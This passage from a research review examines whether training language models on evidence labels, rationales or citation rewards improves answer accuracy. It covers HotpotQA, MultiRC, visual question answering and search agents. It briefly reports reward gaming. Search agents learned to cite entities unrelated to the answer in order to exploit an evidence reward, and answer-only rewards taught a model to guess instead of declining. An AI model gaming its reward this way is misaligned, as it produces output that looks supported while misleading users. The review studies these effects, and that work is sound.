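Among the best models, showing the unselected text added only 0.2 points, even though it meant that a wrong selection no longer removed anything. The best variant that still hid this text reached 71.0 percent, with evidence recall of 82.5 percent. Across all the combinations that Carton and colleagues trained, showing the text was associated with a gain of 1.2 points, compared with 1.7 for the heavier penalty on missed words and 1.5 for selecting whole sentences.

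High recall was not essential either, since the best model without the heavier penalty scored 70.8 with recall of only 47.4 percent. Carton and colleagues report the best of 72 models they trained on MultiRC but chose the plain selector from three, which favours the improved versions. Even so, it is fairly clear that training the selector to match human evidence word for word was a poor way to raise accuracy.

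### Select and Forget on HotpotQA

*F1 is Not Enough!* applied the select-then-predict idea to HotpotQA. Its model, Select and Forget, first predicts which sentences are relevant, then sets the vectors of all other sentences to zero before the answer component receives them. The original model, which it modifies, already trained on gold evidence with a shared encoder, so the experiment measures the effect of restricting the answer component's input, not the effect of adding evidence labels.

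| Score | Shared encoder | Select and Forget |
|---|---|---|
| Answer exact match | 49.48 | 46.09 |
| Answer F1 | 63.76 | 59.99 |
| Evidence exact match | 39.81 | 42.16 |
| Evidence F1 | 79.34 | 80.07 |
| Joint exact match | 22.28 | 22.78 |
| Joint F1 | 52.51 | 50.71 |

Evidence prediction improved slightly, but answer F1 fell by nearly four points. Joint exact match rose, so the new model would look better on that score alone. The share of answers that came from outside the selected sentences dropped from 11.55 to 1.53 percent, so users could more often find the answer in the stated evidence.

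The formulas for *p*₁ and *p*₀ give a two-point drop in accuracy on questions with exact evidence, from 56.0 to 54.0 percent, and a drop of about five points on the rest, from 45.2 to 40.3 percent. This is consistent with the idea that hiding text reduces accuracy most when the selection is wrong, though the two models had exact evidence on different sets of questions.

Missing sentences can't easily explain the whole loss. *F1 is Not Enough!* also tried a training penalty for mismatches between the answer and the evidence. Combined with Select and Forget, the penalty raised evidence recall from 85.45 to 92.03 percent, but answer F1 reached only 60.60, still over three points below the shared encoder.

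Select and Forget also hides less information than Carton and colleagues' selector, because it computes the vectors from the whole text before setting some of them to zero. A selected sentence's vector can therefore still contain information from neighbouring sentences. Accuracy was still clearly lower with this weaker restriction.

### Better evidence for answers that were already right

Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, built a model that can learn to select evidence with or without evidence labels. It pairs the question or claim with each sentence separately and makes a prediction from every pair. The final answer comes from the sentence with the most confident prediction, and the model returns that sentence as its evidence. During training, each sentence's error counts in proportion to its confidence:

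total loss = Σ (confidence weight of sentence *i* × answer loss from sentence *i*)

Since the weights must add up to one, the model can reduce its loss by putting more weight on sentences that lead to right answers. Evidence supervision adds a second loss that falls as the model becomes more confident in the gold sentences. Glockner and colleagues also tested a version that can select two sentences. The scores below are percentages averaged over three training runs. The evidence scores are sentence-level, so they aren't comparable with Carton and colleagues' word-level scores.

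| Dataset and model | Accuracy without evidence labels | Accuracy with them | Evidence F1 without | Evidence F1 with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, one sentence | 90.1 | 90.7 | 79.7 | 91.9 |
| FEVER, two sentences | 90.6 | 91.1 | 83.8 | 91.4 |
| MultiRC, one sentence | 66.8 | 69.1 | 21.4 | 46.1 |
| MultiRC, two sentences | 67.7 | 67.7 | 27.5 | 51.4 |
| Film reviews, one sentence | 60.6 | 85.8 | 40.4 | 72.6 |

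On FEVER and MultiRC, large gains in evidence prediction again came with little or no gain in accuracy. The 2.3-point gain for the one-sentence MultiRC model may be largely due to one bad training run without evidence labels. Glockner and colleagues say that evidence labels mainly made training more stable and did not raise the best accuracy the model could reach.

For proposed MultiRC answers that the one-sentence model correctly accepted, its chosen sentence was gold evidence 79.4 percent of the time when the model was trained without evidence labels and 86.5 percent when it was trained with them. For answers it correctly rejected, the figure rose from 36.2 to 80.3 percent. Most of the improvement in evidence selection was therefore on rejections that the model could already get right without finding the gold sentence. It could often reject a wrong answer simply because no sentence seemed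 to support it.

Film reviews were an exception. Evidence labels raised the model's accuracy by 25 points when it classified reviews as favourable or unfavourable. A critic may praise the actors in four sentences and condemn the film in the fifth. A model trained only on the overall verdict can't easily identify the fifth sentence as the most important, and it may learn to treat praise as a sign of a bad review. Evidence labels prevent this by marking the sentence that matters. But BERT reached 90.1 percent by processing the whole review, so the labels mostly made up for a weakness of models that judge one sentence at a time.

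### Random evidence as a control

An accuracy gain from evidence labels doesn't prove that the model learned to use better evidence. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) tested this in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about an image and the evidence consists of regions of that image. The paper studied two training methods, HINT and SCR, which penalize a model when its answers are more sensitive to other regions than to those that people consider important.

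Their main dataset, VQA-CPv2, has different answer patterns in its training and test questions. For example, a model might learn to answer "yes" to a kind of question whose answer in the test is usually "no". HINT and SCR had raised accuracy on this test by eight to ten points, apparently by making models use the right part of the picture.

Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with wrong evidence. In one version they reversed the human importance scores, so the model learned to focus on irrelevant regions. In others they used random scores that either stayed fixed or changed on every pass through the training data.

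| Regions marked as important | HINT, test accuracy | SCR, test accuracy | HINT, training accuracy | SCR, training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.1 | 40.1 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| Relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 | 73.9 | 75.9 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 | 71.2 | 75.7 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 72.0 | 70.0 |
| Random, changing | 48.1 | 49.2 | 71.9 | 69.6 |

Models trained with the wrong evidence were as accurate as those trained with the right evidence. The models trained with human evidence focused on relevant regions more often than the others, but they were no more accurate.

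Shrestha and colleagues explain the gains as regularization, which means keeping a model from fitting its training data too closely. The extra penalty interfered with training, as the lower training accuracy shows, and made the model rely less on answer patterns that were misleading at test time. They checked this with a penalty that uses no evidence at all. For 1 percent of the training questions, it pushed the scores of all possible answers towards zero, including the correct one:

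total loss = error against the correct answer + error against a score of zero for every answer

This raised test accuracy to 48.9 percent. On VQAv2, a related dataset where the usual answer patterns still hold at test time, HINT and SCR lowered accuracy from 64.4 to 61.3 percent. This drop also fits the regularization account.

Some of the gains in the text experiments could also come from regularization, because Yang and colleagues and Ho and colleagues compared models with and without evidence labels but did not compare real labels with random ones. The VQAv2 result makes this less likely for gains on ordinary test questions, but only a control with random labels could rule it out.

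### Two replies to the random-evidence result

*VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) introduced a training method whose results did depend on human evidence. Besides rewarding agreement with human importance scores, the method trains the model to answer correctly from the important regions alone, to have low confidence when given only unimportant regions, and to give unimportant regions little weight. On questions about computer-generated scenes, where answer patterns differed between training and testing, accuracy rose from 36.8 percent to 43.8 percent with human evidence and fell to 33.3 percent with random evidence. Regularization alone can't explain the gap of more than ten points between human and random evidence.

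Better agreement with human evidence doesn't explain the gain either. Ying and colleagues measured how closely the model's ranking of image regions matched the human ranking. The correlation was lower for the full method (22.7 percent) than for the original model (28.8 percent). Training only for agreement raised it to 37.2 percent but gave a smaller gain in accuracy. They also found that predictions with human-like explanations were more often right when those explanations were faithful, but that agreement with people had almost no relation to accuracy when the explanations were unfaithful.

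Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that these methods had little chance to work with the usual data. Visual question-answering models often receive a list of objects from a detection program instead of the picture, and the program misses or misidentifies many objects. If the program labels a cow as a horse, teaching the model to rely on that object won't help it name the cow. In experiments on GQA, a dataset with detailed labels for the objects in each picture, only 30 percent of the training questions and 26 to 27 percent of the test questions came with all the relevant visual information.

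The evidence labels were also inaccurate, because researchers had marked objects as relevant based only on their position. They marked an average of 5.4 objects per question, but only 2.6 of these also had the right content, so more than half were irrelevant.

Reich and Schultz added the missing information to the training data, corrected the labels, and tested on questions for which the program had found everything relevant. On the original data with shifted answer patterns, VisFIS had raised accuracy by 0.9 points, while HINT and SCR had slightly lowered it. With these changes, the gains were 6.3 points for VisFIS, 1.6 for HINT and 1.8 for SCR. The methods showed no consistent benefit on a second dataset, VQA-HAT. Its questions often depend on common sense, and its pictures have much less detailed labels.

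These results show that poor data can hide the value of good evidence, but HINT and SCR may still not have used good evidence in the earlier experiments, where random regions worked equally well. The corrections also rely on detailed human labels for each picture, which most real systems don't have.

### When evidence labels help

Evidence labels are most likely to raise accuracy when they contain information that the model can't easily learn from the correct answers, which is more likely when training data is scarce. On FEVER, Glockner and colleagues found that evidence supervision gave an extra benefit when they trained on small samples. With plenty of data, the model could mostly learn which sentences were useful without evidence labels. The same experiment on MultiRC showed no such benefit, so a small dataset alone is not enough for evidence labels to help.

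The labels also have to be accurate, and the evidence has to be in the model's input. If the answer component receives only the selected text, the selector has to keep almost all the relevant evidence, even if it also keeps some irrelevant sentences. If the answer component receives the full input, a poor selection does less harm, but a good one may also have little effect.

Evidence labels may help only on questions where shortcuts fail. Glockner and colleagues tested their models on 717 FEVER examples from a set designed so that a claim's wording doesn't give away its label. Average F1 was 65.1 percent without evidence labels and 67.8 percent with them, while the difference on the ordinary test was 0.6 points. However, results varied widely between training runs, and both scores were far below the 90 percent that the models reached on ordinary FEVER questions. *Learning from Sufficient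 Rationales* also cites a 2025 experiment in which training on rationales did not necessarily improve classification outside the original domain.

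## Training language models to explain or cite: what happens to accuracy

Developers shape the evidence that current language models write mainly by fine-tuning them on written rationales, using reinforcement learning to reward good evidence or citations, or checking or restricting their quotations as they write. For questions about documents, rewarding models for finding evidence in long texts raised accuracy the most, by up to 16 points. Checking citations made the citations much better but left average accuracy almost unchanged.

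### Fine-tuning on written rationales

In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained the language model LLaMA-2-7B twice on each of 18 tasks, once to write only the answer and once to write a rationale followed by the answer. GPT-3.5 wrote the training rationales, and the researchers kept only those that ended in the right answer.

Rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 points on all four sets of maths problems and also helped on two sets of school science questions, but accuracy fell on 11 of the 18 tasks. Accuracy fell by 9.2 points on QQP, where the model judges whether two questions mean the same thing, though better training settings reduced that loss to 4.7 points. Most of the tasks were short classification or maths problems with no document to consult, so the results are more relevant to written reasoning than to evidence from a source.

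To see what went wrong, Zhu and colleagues examined 100 questions that the rationale-trained model got wrong and the answers-only model got right.

| Problem | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unreasonable rationale | 57% | Jeffrey stays up later than Hunter because one of them wakes up late. The rationale says the late riser is "the other person" and picks Hunter. |
| Trivial rationale | 23% | The model must classify a question about a baseball player's position. The rationale only repeats the question, and the model picks the wrong category. |
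| Off-topic rationale | 18% | A technology company postpones a conference. The rationale discusses the company's decision and files the story under business instead of technology. |
| Answer contradicts rationale | 2% | The rationale points to Adam, but the answer is Joseph. |

In 98 of the 100 failures, the answer was consistent with the rationale, but the rationale was bad. The training rationales don't seem to be at fault. GPT-4o reviewed 360 of them and marked only one as unhelpful, and a human reviewer disagreed with that judgment. Because all 100 cases are failures, they can't be used to measure how often a rationale corrected a mistake.

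On three tasks, Zhu and colleagues replaced the rationales with meaningless tokens of about the same length. Accuracy returned to roughly the level of the answers-only model, so the content of the rationales had caused the loss, not their length.

Rationales helped most on tasks where the answers-only model did badly, with a correlation of 0.93. Part of this correlation is automatic, because the gain is calculated by subtracting the answers-only model's score, so a low score makes the gain larger. The length of the rationales that LLaMA-2 wrote before this training is another measure of difficulty that avoids this problem, and its correlation with the gain was still 0.71. The length of GPT-3.5's rationales had no correlation with the gain.

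### Better rationales with the same answers

Keeping every rationale that ends in the right answer works well only if right answers usually come from sound reasoning. *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2024) found that they often don't. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several facts, Llama-2 7B gave the right answer in 59 percent of its solutions. GPT-4 judged the rationale valid in only 19 percent of those correct solutions, partly because a model can get many yes/no questions right by guessing.

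Kawabata and Sugawara then trained a verifier, a second model that scores several solutions and picks the best. They varied the share of its positive training examples that had valid rationales. In the test, the verifier chose among five solutions to each question:

- one with a right answer and a valid rationale
- two with right answers and invalid rationales
- two with wrong answers and invalid rationales

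As the share of valid rationales in training rose, the verifier picked the valid solution more often, but it picked right answers about as often as before. This could happen if the verifier switched from a solution with a right answer and a bad rationale to one with the same answer and a good rationale.

Kawabata and Sugawara also developed REPS, which needs no human labels. Llama-2 compares pairs of its own rationales for correct answers in a knockout tournament, and the winner becomes a training example for the verifier. The table gives percentages for rationale accuracy, which is how often the verifier picks the valid solution in the five-way test, and answer accuracy, which comes from a separate test with five ordinary solutions per question.

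| Dataset | Rationale accuracy, ordinary training | Rationale accuracy, REPS | Answer accuracy, ordinary training | Answer accuracy, REPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 38.90 | 53.05 | 52.40 | 54.75 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 36.02 | 40.90 | 45.80 | 46.90 |
| StrategyQA | 30.13 | 38.96 | 67.10 | 67.25 |

Answer accuracy rose by about 28 questions out of 1,172 on ARC-Challenge, 11 out of 1,000 on DROP and one out of 687 on StrategyQA.

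### What a reward for the answer leaves open

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a question, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Often the score depends only on the final answer. For example, Search-R1 is a method for training search agents, which are language models that run searches before they answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists its reward as exact match. With this reward, a correct answer gets the same score whether the model guessed it, remembered it from training or found it in the right document.

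Wrong answers and refusals also both score zero, so guessing carries no penalty. *EchoSpec* (2026) measured the effect on questions whose evidence was missing from the searchable documents. Before Search-R1 training, the model Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 47 percent of them. Within 100 training steps, this fell to between 3 and 14 percent, depending on the run.

Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026), in *LongRLVR*, prove that an answer-only reward can also be a weak signal for finding evidence. In their set-up, a model reads a long document divided into numbered passages, lists the passages it needs and then answers. Let *p* be the probability that it lists a particular passage. The strength with which training pushes the model to list that passage more often is

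*p*(1 − *p*) × (average reward when it lists the passage − average reward when it does not)

If an answer requires several passages, listing one of them helps only when the model has also listed the others. Suppose a question requires four passages, the model lists each with an independent probability of 10 percent, and a right answer earns a reward of 1. The model lists any given three of them in one attempt out of a thousand, so the training signal for listing the fourth is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.00009. Rewarding each needed passage directly with 1 would give a signal of 0.09, a thousand times stronger.

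The proof assumes that the chance of a right answer depends only on which needed passages the model lists. But the model still has the whole document when it answers, so it may use a passage it didn't list. In that case, an answer-only reward could improve the model's reading without improving its list.

### Rewarding evidence in long documents

Chen and colleagues add an evidence score to the reward. It is a version of F1 that gives recall more weight than precision, and it enters the total in two places:

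total reward = answer score + 0.1 × evidence score + 0.9 × answer score × evidence score

| Attempt | Answer-only reward | Reward with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, perfect evidence | 1 | 2 |
| Right answer, no correct evidence | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong answer, perfect evidence | 0 | 0.1 |
| Wrong answer, no correct evidence | 0 | 0 |

The model gets a small reward for good evidence even when its answer is wrong, but it gets most of the evidence reward only when its answer is right.

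Chen and colleagues trained three models on 46,000 questions about books, papers and computer code. Gao and Marttinen (2026) ran a similar comparison in *MAVEN* with 9,000 questions, some from HotpotQA. They tested a plain evidence F1 reward and their own method, also called MAVEN, which rewards each step in collecting evidence. Both papers report accuracy on LongBench v2, a multiple-choice test on long documents.

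| Study and model | Before training | Answer reward only | With evidence-overlap reward | With MAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 30.4 | 32.4 | 36.2 | – |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 33.0 | 32.4 | 38.6 | – |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B-1M | 40.2 | 39.8 | 46.5 | – |
| Gao and Marttinen, Llama-3.1-8B | 29.9 | 32.0 | 33.0 | 36.6 |
| Gao and Marttinen, Qwen2.5-14B | 38.0 | 38.8 | 40.1 | 43.5 |
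| Gao and Marttinen, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 43.7 | 43.5 | 44.6 | 48.8 |

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, adding the evidence reward raised scores by 3.8 to 6.7 points over answer-only training. The gains were larger on RULER-QA, an artificial test of multi-hop questions, where the 14B model, for example, rose from 73.2 to 88.9 percent. During training, evidence recall soon stopped rising under the answer-only reward but kept improving under the combined reward.

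A similar reward added only 1.0 to 1.3 points in Gao and Marttinen's experiment, much less than in Chen and colleagues', though accuracy rose for all three models on all three tests. Gao and Marttinen used a fifth as many training questions and an F1 that gave precision and recall equal weight. Unlike them, Chen and colleagues made most of the evidence reward depend on a right answer. Any of these differences could explain the smaller gain, and neither paper tests them separately.

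MAVEN added another 3.4 to 4.2 points on LongBench v2. In this method, the model builds a list of evidence and can add passages, drop them or explain how two of them fit together. A separate language model, which doesn't change during training, measures how predictable the right answer is from the question and the current list:

value = (loss without evidence − loss with the current list) ÷ loss without evidence

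The loss is low when this second model gives the right answer a high probability. Suppose the loss is 2.0 without evidence and 0.8 with the current list, and removing a misleading passage lowers it to 0.5. The value rises from 0.60 to 0.75, so the removal is credited with 0.15. Some passages are useful only when combined with others found later. MAVEN credits these at the end, based on how much the final value would fall without them.

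The plain F1 reward measures agreement with gold evidence, whereas MAVEN rewards evidence that makes the right answer easier to predict. Gao and Marttinen also checked the evidence on 150 questions. Qwen2.5-14B found many more gold passages after training with the F1 reward but still kept many irrelevant ones. With MAVEN, it kept over 85 percent of the gold passages and fewer irrelevant ones. Rewarding only the final list did substantially worse than rewarding each step, so the timing of the reward seems to matter as well as its content.

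### Rewards for search agents

*R-Search* (2025) trains a search agent to write out its evidence before it answers. The reward depends on whether a separate model can get the right answer from that evidence. In two sets of results, adding the evidence step and its reward raised the HotpotQA score from 53.4 to 54.4 and from 61.9 to 64.4. Scores on the other six datasets also rose, by 0.1 to 7.5 points. Because the evidence step and the reward were added together, we can't tell how much each contributed.

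Other designs reward different kinds of evidence. *SIGHT* (2026) gives a reward of 0.2 when the final answer is wrong but the quoted evidence contains the correct answer. For the Malfunkshun question, this would reward quoting sentence 1 but not the sentences that identify Andrew Wood. *SEEDS* (2026) avoids this problem on HotpotQA by rewarding the agent for opening any article with gold evidence, even if the article doesn't contain the answer.

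Agents can also exploit an evidence reward. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) rewards agents for citing support for a set of facts that lead to the answer. Without the requirement that the facts connect to the answer, agents learned to find entities that fitted individual facts but were unrelated to the answer, and performance fell substantially. Performance peaked at an evidence reward weight of 0.3 and declined at higher weights.

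### Checking citations as the model writes

*VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) improves citations without training the model that answers. The model first writes a cited answer from five retrieved passages. It then reads each passage separately and writes down anything that helps answer the question. An entailment model, which judges whether one text implies another, removes statements that the passages don't support. Finally, the language model combines the remaining statements into one answer and keeps their citations.

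Qian and colleagues compared this with ordinary prompting on four datasets. The answer score is the share of reference answers or claims that appear in the response.

| Model | Answer score, ordinary | Answer score, VeriCite | Citation F1, ordinary | Citation F1, VeriCite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 44.4 | 56.4 |
| Gemma2-9B | 23.2 | 23.8 | 50.0 | 57.2 |
| GLM4-9B | 27.8 | 28.2 | 43.8 | 49.7 |
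| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.0 | 27.7 | 48.2 | 59.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 30.6 | 30.6 | 47.2 | 57.6 |

Citation F1 rose by 6 to 12 points, while average answer scores changed by less than one point. Answer scores changed more on individual datasets. All five models improved by 1.5 to 4.5 points on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, but got worse by 1.4 to 2.2 points on ELI5, which asks for long explanations.

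The gain on ASQA came mainly from reading each passage separately, which found more of the answers. When Qian and colleagues removed that step for Llama3-8B, the answer score fell from 41.63 to 38.57, about the same as with ordinary prompting. Removing the entailment check on citations instead left the answer score almost unchanged at 41.59, but lowered citation F1 from 77.73 to 68.91.

They also tested APO, an earlier method that trains models to write well-supported answers. It raised the average answer scores of Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B but lowered their citation F1.

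Citation gains like these depend on a reliable automatic scorer. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) tested how well such scorers match human judgements of support. One entailment model ranked a supported statement above an unsupported one 90 percent of the time on a set of short claims, but only 53 percent of the time on a set of long answers, where chance is 50 percent. Two other entailment-based scorers did better on the long answers.

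### Forcing quotations to be exact

Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, prevent a model from misquoting once it has properly started a quotation. After the model writes an opening square bracket to start the quotation, the program sets the probability of every token to zero unless it continues an exact passage from the source or closes the bracket. Between 98 and 100 percent of the quotations were exact. The rest probably came from cases where the model wrote the bracket and the next letter as a single token, which didn't trigger the restriction.

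The table compares this with a model that quotes freely, using averages over four tests. The answer scores cover only the quoted part of each response.

| Model | Exact quotations, free | Exact quotations, forced | Answer exact match, free | Answer exact match, forced | Answer F1, free | Answer F1, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.0 | 100.0 | 20.1 | 21.4 | 37.4 | 36.8 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 63.9 | 98.5 | 24.1 | 28.4 | 47.5 | 47.3 |
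| Qwen3-4B | 87.1 | 100.0 | 32.8 | 32.6 | 51.6 | 49.2 |

Exact match rose for two of the three models, but F1 fell slightly for all three. The largest gain was Mistral-Nemo's, from 30.9 to 41.5 percent exact match, on medical questions whose answers are word-for-word options in the source. Because exact match requires identical wording, part of this gain may come from better copying rather than better choices. On aerospace questions with four irrelevant passages added, the same model's exact match fell from 29.9 to 26.0 percent, although its quotations became far more accurate.

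Signé and colleagues point out that the model chooses what to quote, so an exact quotation can still be the wrong one for the question.

### What the successful methods had in common

Accuracy rose most when training helped the model with something it had to do before answering, which was working through intermediate steps in maths and finding a few relevant passages among many thousands of words in long documents. *EchoSpec* describes a similar difficulty in search agents, which weighed evidence well once they had it but often stopped searching too early. VeriCite's entailment check, by contrast, can delete an unsupported statement but can't supply a missing fact.

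This may be why evidence rewards helped more here than evidence labels did in most of the earlier training experiments, which used much shorter texts. But document length is only part of the explanation. For Chen and colleagues' 14B model, the gain on RULER-QA grew from 9 points at 32,000 tokens to 19 points at 128,000, while the gain on LongBench v2 was about 7 points whether documents were short, medium or long.

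The successful rewards also tied evidence to the answer. When Chen and colleagues rewarded evidence alone, recall became very high and accuracy on LongBench v2 rose quickly but later declined. The combined reward kept improving both recall and accuracy.

In their main comparisons, neither Chen and colleagues nor Gao and Marttinen include random evidence, the control that undermined earlier claims about visual question answering. Accuracy rose early under the evidence-only reward, which suggests that learning to find the right passages helped. But these accuracy scores can't show whether the model used the passages it listed.

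## Tests that supply the right evidence: why answers still go wrong

Giving a model the right evidence usually makes it more accurate, but many of its answers are still wrong. When the original HotpotQA model received only the gold sentences, its answer F1 rose from 56 to 67 percent, compared with 91 percent for people. Some medium-sized recent models reach 77 to 80 percent with gold evidence, so perfect evidence prediction would not remove all their errors.

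### How an oracle test works

In an oracle test, researchers give a model the gold evidence, as a perfect search would, and score its answers as usual. If that evidence is complete, wrong answers can't be due to a failure to find it. The gain over the model's normal score is a rough estimate of how much perfect evidence selection would help.

That estimate can be too high, because removing the rest of the text also makes the task easier. The five gold sentences for the Malfunkshun question name only two bands, and one of them, Mother Love Bone, is in the question. A model could get the right answer by picking the other band, without working out who Andrew Wood was. If the text also includes sentence 3, Pearl Jam becomes another candidate, so this shortcut is less reliable.

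The estimate can also be too low. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, points out that gold evidence may leave out neighbouring sentences or alternative names that would help. In a test on artificial documents, the model Qwen2.5-14B had an answer F1 of 90.3 percent with gold evidence and 97.5 percent with passages from a simple keyword search.

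### HotpotQA with only the gold text

Yang and colleagues ran an oracle test on their 2018 model. The first row below is the model trained without evidence supervision.

| Text the model received | Answer exact match | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten paragraphs | 42.79 | 56.19 |
| The two gold paragraphs | 48.38 | 63.58 |
| The gold sentences | 51.95 | 66.98 |

The ten paragraphs always include the two gold ones, so the model received no new information in the second and third tests. Removing the eight irrelevant paragraphs added 7.4 points of F1, and removing the other sentences from the gold paragraphs added another 3.4. Together, these gains are about five times the 2.1 points the model gained from evidence supervision.

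The human F1 of 91.40 is more than 24 points higher than the model's best score, but the real gap is probably smaller. The model did better on the 1,000 questions that the crowd workers answered, where its joint exact match was 20.06 percent instead of 11.56. When it received only the gold paragraphs for these questions, it identified supporting sentences as well as a crowd worker did but still gave fewer right answers.

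Xia tested three newer models on 200 HotpotQA questions with four kinds of input. The table gives answer F1 in percent.

| Model | No text | Search results | All passages | Gold passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.1 | 59.0 | 73.3 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.1 | 55.8 | 68.9 | 79.5 |
| Gemma3-12B | 29.1 | 56.1 | 66.8 | 79.1 |

To separate the use of evidence from prior knowledge, Xia calculates how much of the possible benefit a model obtains from a given input:

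share of benefit = (score with that input − score with no text) ÷ (score with gold passages − score with no text)

Applied to the averages in the table, this gives 94 percent for Qwen2.5-14B with all passages, but only 75 percent for Gemma3-12B.

Answer scores were 3 to 12 points higher with gold passages than with the full set of passages, and 18 to 24 points higher than with the search results. The search returned only three short pieces of text, which often left out part of the evidence. Better evidence selection can therefore help much more when the evidence might otherwise be missing than when it is already in the model's input.

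### Complete reasoning chains

A model that combines facts should do better with both gold paragraphs of a multi-hop question than with one. In *Do Multi-hop Readers Dream of Reasoning Chains?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2019) tested this on HotpotQA, excluding comparison questions. In each pair of gold paragraphs, they put the one containing the answer second. For the Malfunkshun question, the paragraph on Mother Love Bone would come first because it identifies Andrew Wood, followed by the paragraph on *Return to Olympus*. They trained and tested models either on both paragraphs or on the answer paragraph alone.

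| Model | Answer paragraph alone | Both, random order | Both, correct order | Both, correct order, redesigned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 HotpotQA model | 70.00 | 69.80 | 70.75 | 74.26 |
| BERT | 77.86 | 75.27 | 79.15 | 80.77 |

*Answer F1, in percent.*

The first paragraph added only 0.75 points for the HotpotQA model and 1.29 for BERT. Two paragraphs in random order gave worse results than one, even though they contained more of the evidence.

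One possible explanation is that these questions didn't need the first paragraph. If a question asks for a sports team and the answer paragraph mentions only one, a model can choose that team without using the information that connects it to the question. Wang and colleagues checked this by changing how the models process the text. For each word of the answer paragraph, the redesigned model gathers related information from the question and, separately, from the first paragraph, then uses both to choose the answer.

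With this design, the HotpotQA model scored 4.3 points higher on both paragraphs than the original model did on the answer paragraph alone. For BERT, the gain was 2.9 points. When the redesigned HotpotQA model received two copies of the answer paragraph as a control, its F1 was only 70.23. The gain therefore came from the first paragraph, which the original models had mostly failed to use.

### Varying how much of the evidence a model receives

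In *Better Retrieval May Not Lead to Better Question Answering*, Liang, Khot and colleagues (2022) simulated search programs of different quality by randomly replacing some of each question's gold paragraphs with irrelevant paragraphs from a real search. This let them set recall, the share of gold paragraphs the model receives, anywhere from 20 to 100 percent. At each level, they trained and tested the model UnifiedQA-large.

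The tests used HotpotQA and StrategyQA. StrategyQA's yes/no questions don't spell out the steps needed to answer them. Recall rose by 80 points, so the last column below divides each gain by eight to show the gain per 10 points of recall.

| Questions | Score at 20% recall | Score at 100% recall | Gain per ten points of recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (accuracy) | 63 | 66 | 0.4 |
| HotpotQA, yes/no (accuracy) | 70.9 | 79.8 | 1.1 |
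| HotpotQA, answers taken from the text (F1) | about 30 | about 70 | about 5 |

Answer format explains part of the difference. A model can guess "yes" without evidence, but it can't copy a name from a paragraph it never received. Format doesn't explain why StrategyQA gained less than HotpotQA's yes/no questions, though. On HotpotQA, the model was much more accurate with all the gold paragraphs than with only some of them. On StrategyQA, having all of them made little difference, and the model did almost as well with irrelevant paragraphs alone.

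People who could search Wikipedia answered 87 percent of a sample of 100 StrategyQA questions correctly, whereas UnifiedQA reached only 72.5 percent even with all the annotators' gold paragraphs and no irrelevant ones. Liang and colleagues recommend improving how models use the gold paragraphs for such questions before improving the search. UnifiedQA is much weaker than current models, so the sizes of these gains are out of date, but the simulation still shows that the value of better evidence can depend strongly on the question.

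### When the right passage lacks the needed fact

Gold evidence may be incomplete. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Mo, Mo and Zhu, 2026) looked for this problem in MuSiQue, a dataset that breaks each question into two to four steps and gives a gold passage for each. In the paper's system, GPT-4.1-mini writes a sub-question, receives three passages from a keyword search, and repeats this until it can answer. The same model then judged whether the passages collected so far contained the fact needed at each step.

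In one example from the judge's instructions, the question is where Trey Parker was born. The passage describes *South Park* and names Parker as one of its creators, but it can't be used to answer the question because it doesn't give his birthplace.

Of 6,401 steps, 30.7 percent lacked the gold passage. Another 27.3 percent had it, but the judge found that the text lacked the needed fact. Mo and colleagues call the latter "extraction failures". The name is slightly misleading because the judge checks whether the text contains the fact, not whether the answering model extracts it.

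They also report that extraction failures stay at about 9 percent at every step, but are 27.3 percent overall. The overall rate counts gold passages among all those collected over several steps, while the per-step rate counts a gold passage only if the search finds it at the step that needs it.

| Result | Passages from several steps | Passages from the current step |
|---|---|---|
| Gold passage missing | 1,962 (30.7%) | 3,129 (48.9%) |
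| Gold passage found, fact judged missing | 1,749 (27.3%) | 598 (9.3%) |
| Gold passage found, fact judged present | 2,690 (42.0%) | 2,677 (41.8%) |

The paper's main claim, that missing facts account for nearly half of all failures, depends on which count is used. Missing facts account for 47 percent of failures on the first count but only 16 percent on the second.

The second count is probably more reliable. The first includes 1,164 more steps with a gold passage, but the judge found the needed fact in only 13 more. For gold passages from the current step, the judge found the fact 82 percent of the time. The passages' contents are unlikely to explain such a large difference, and the judge may not have seen the additional passages at all. Even the 9 percent may be slightly too high, because when the judge disagreed with human annotators, it had usually marked a fact as missing that they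 considered present.

Mo and colleagues then tried to improve the search. They replaced the keyword search with Contriever, which compares the meaning of texts, but accuracy barely changed, going from 51.9 to 51.2 percent. However, a different search program doesn't necessarily find better passages. Reranking raised accuracy from 51.8 to 60.9 percent. For this, the system fetched 20 passages at each step, scored them with a second model and kept the best three.

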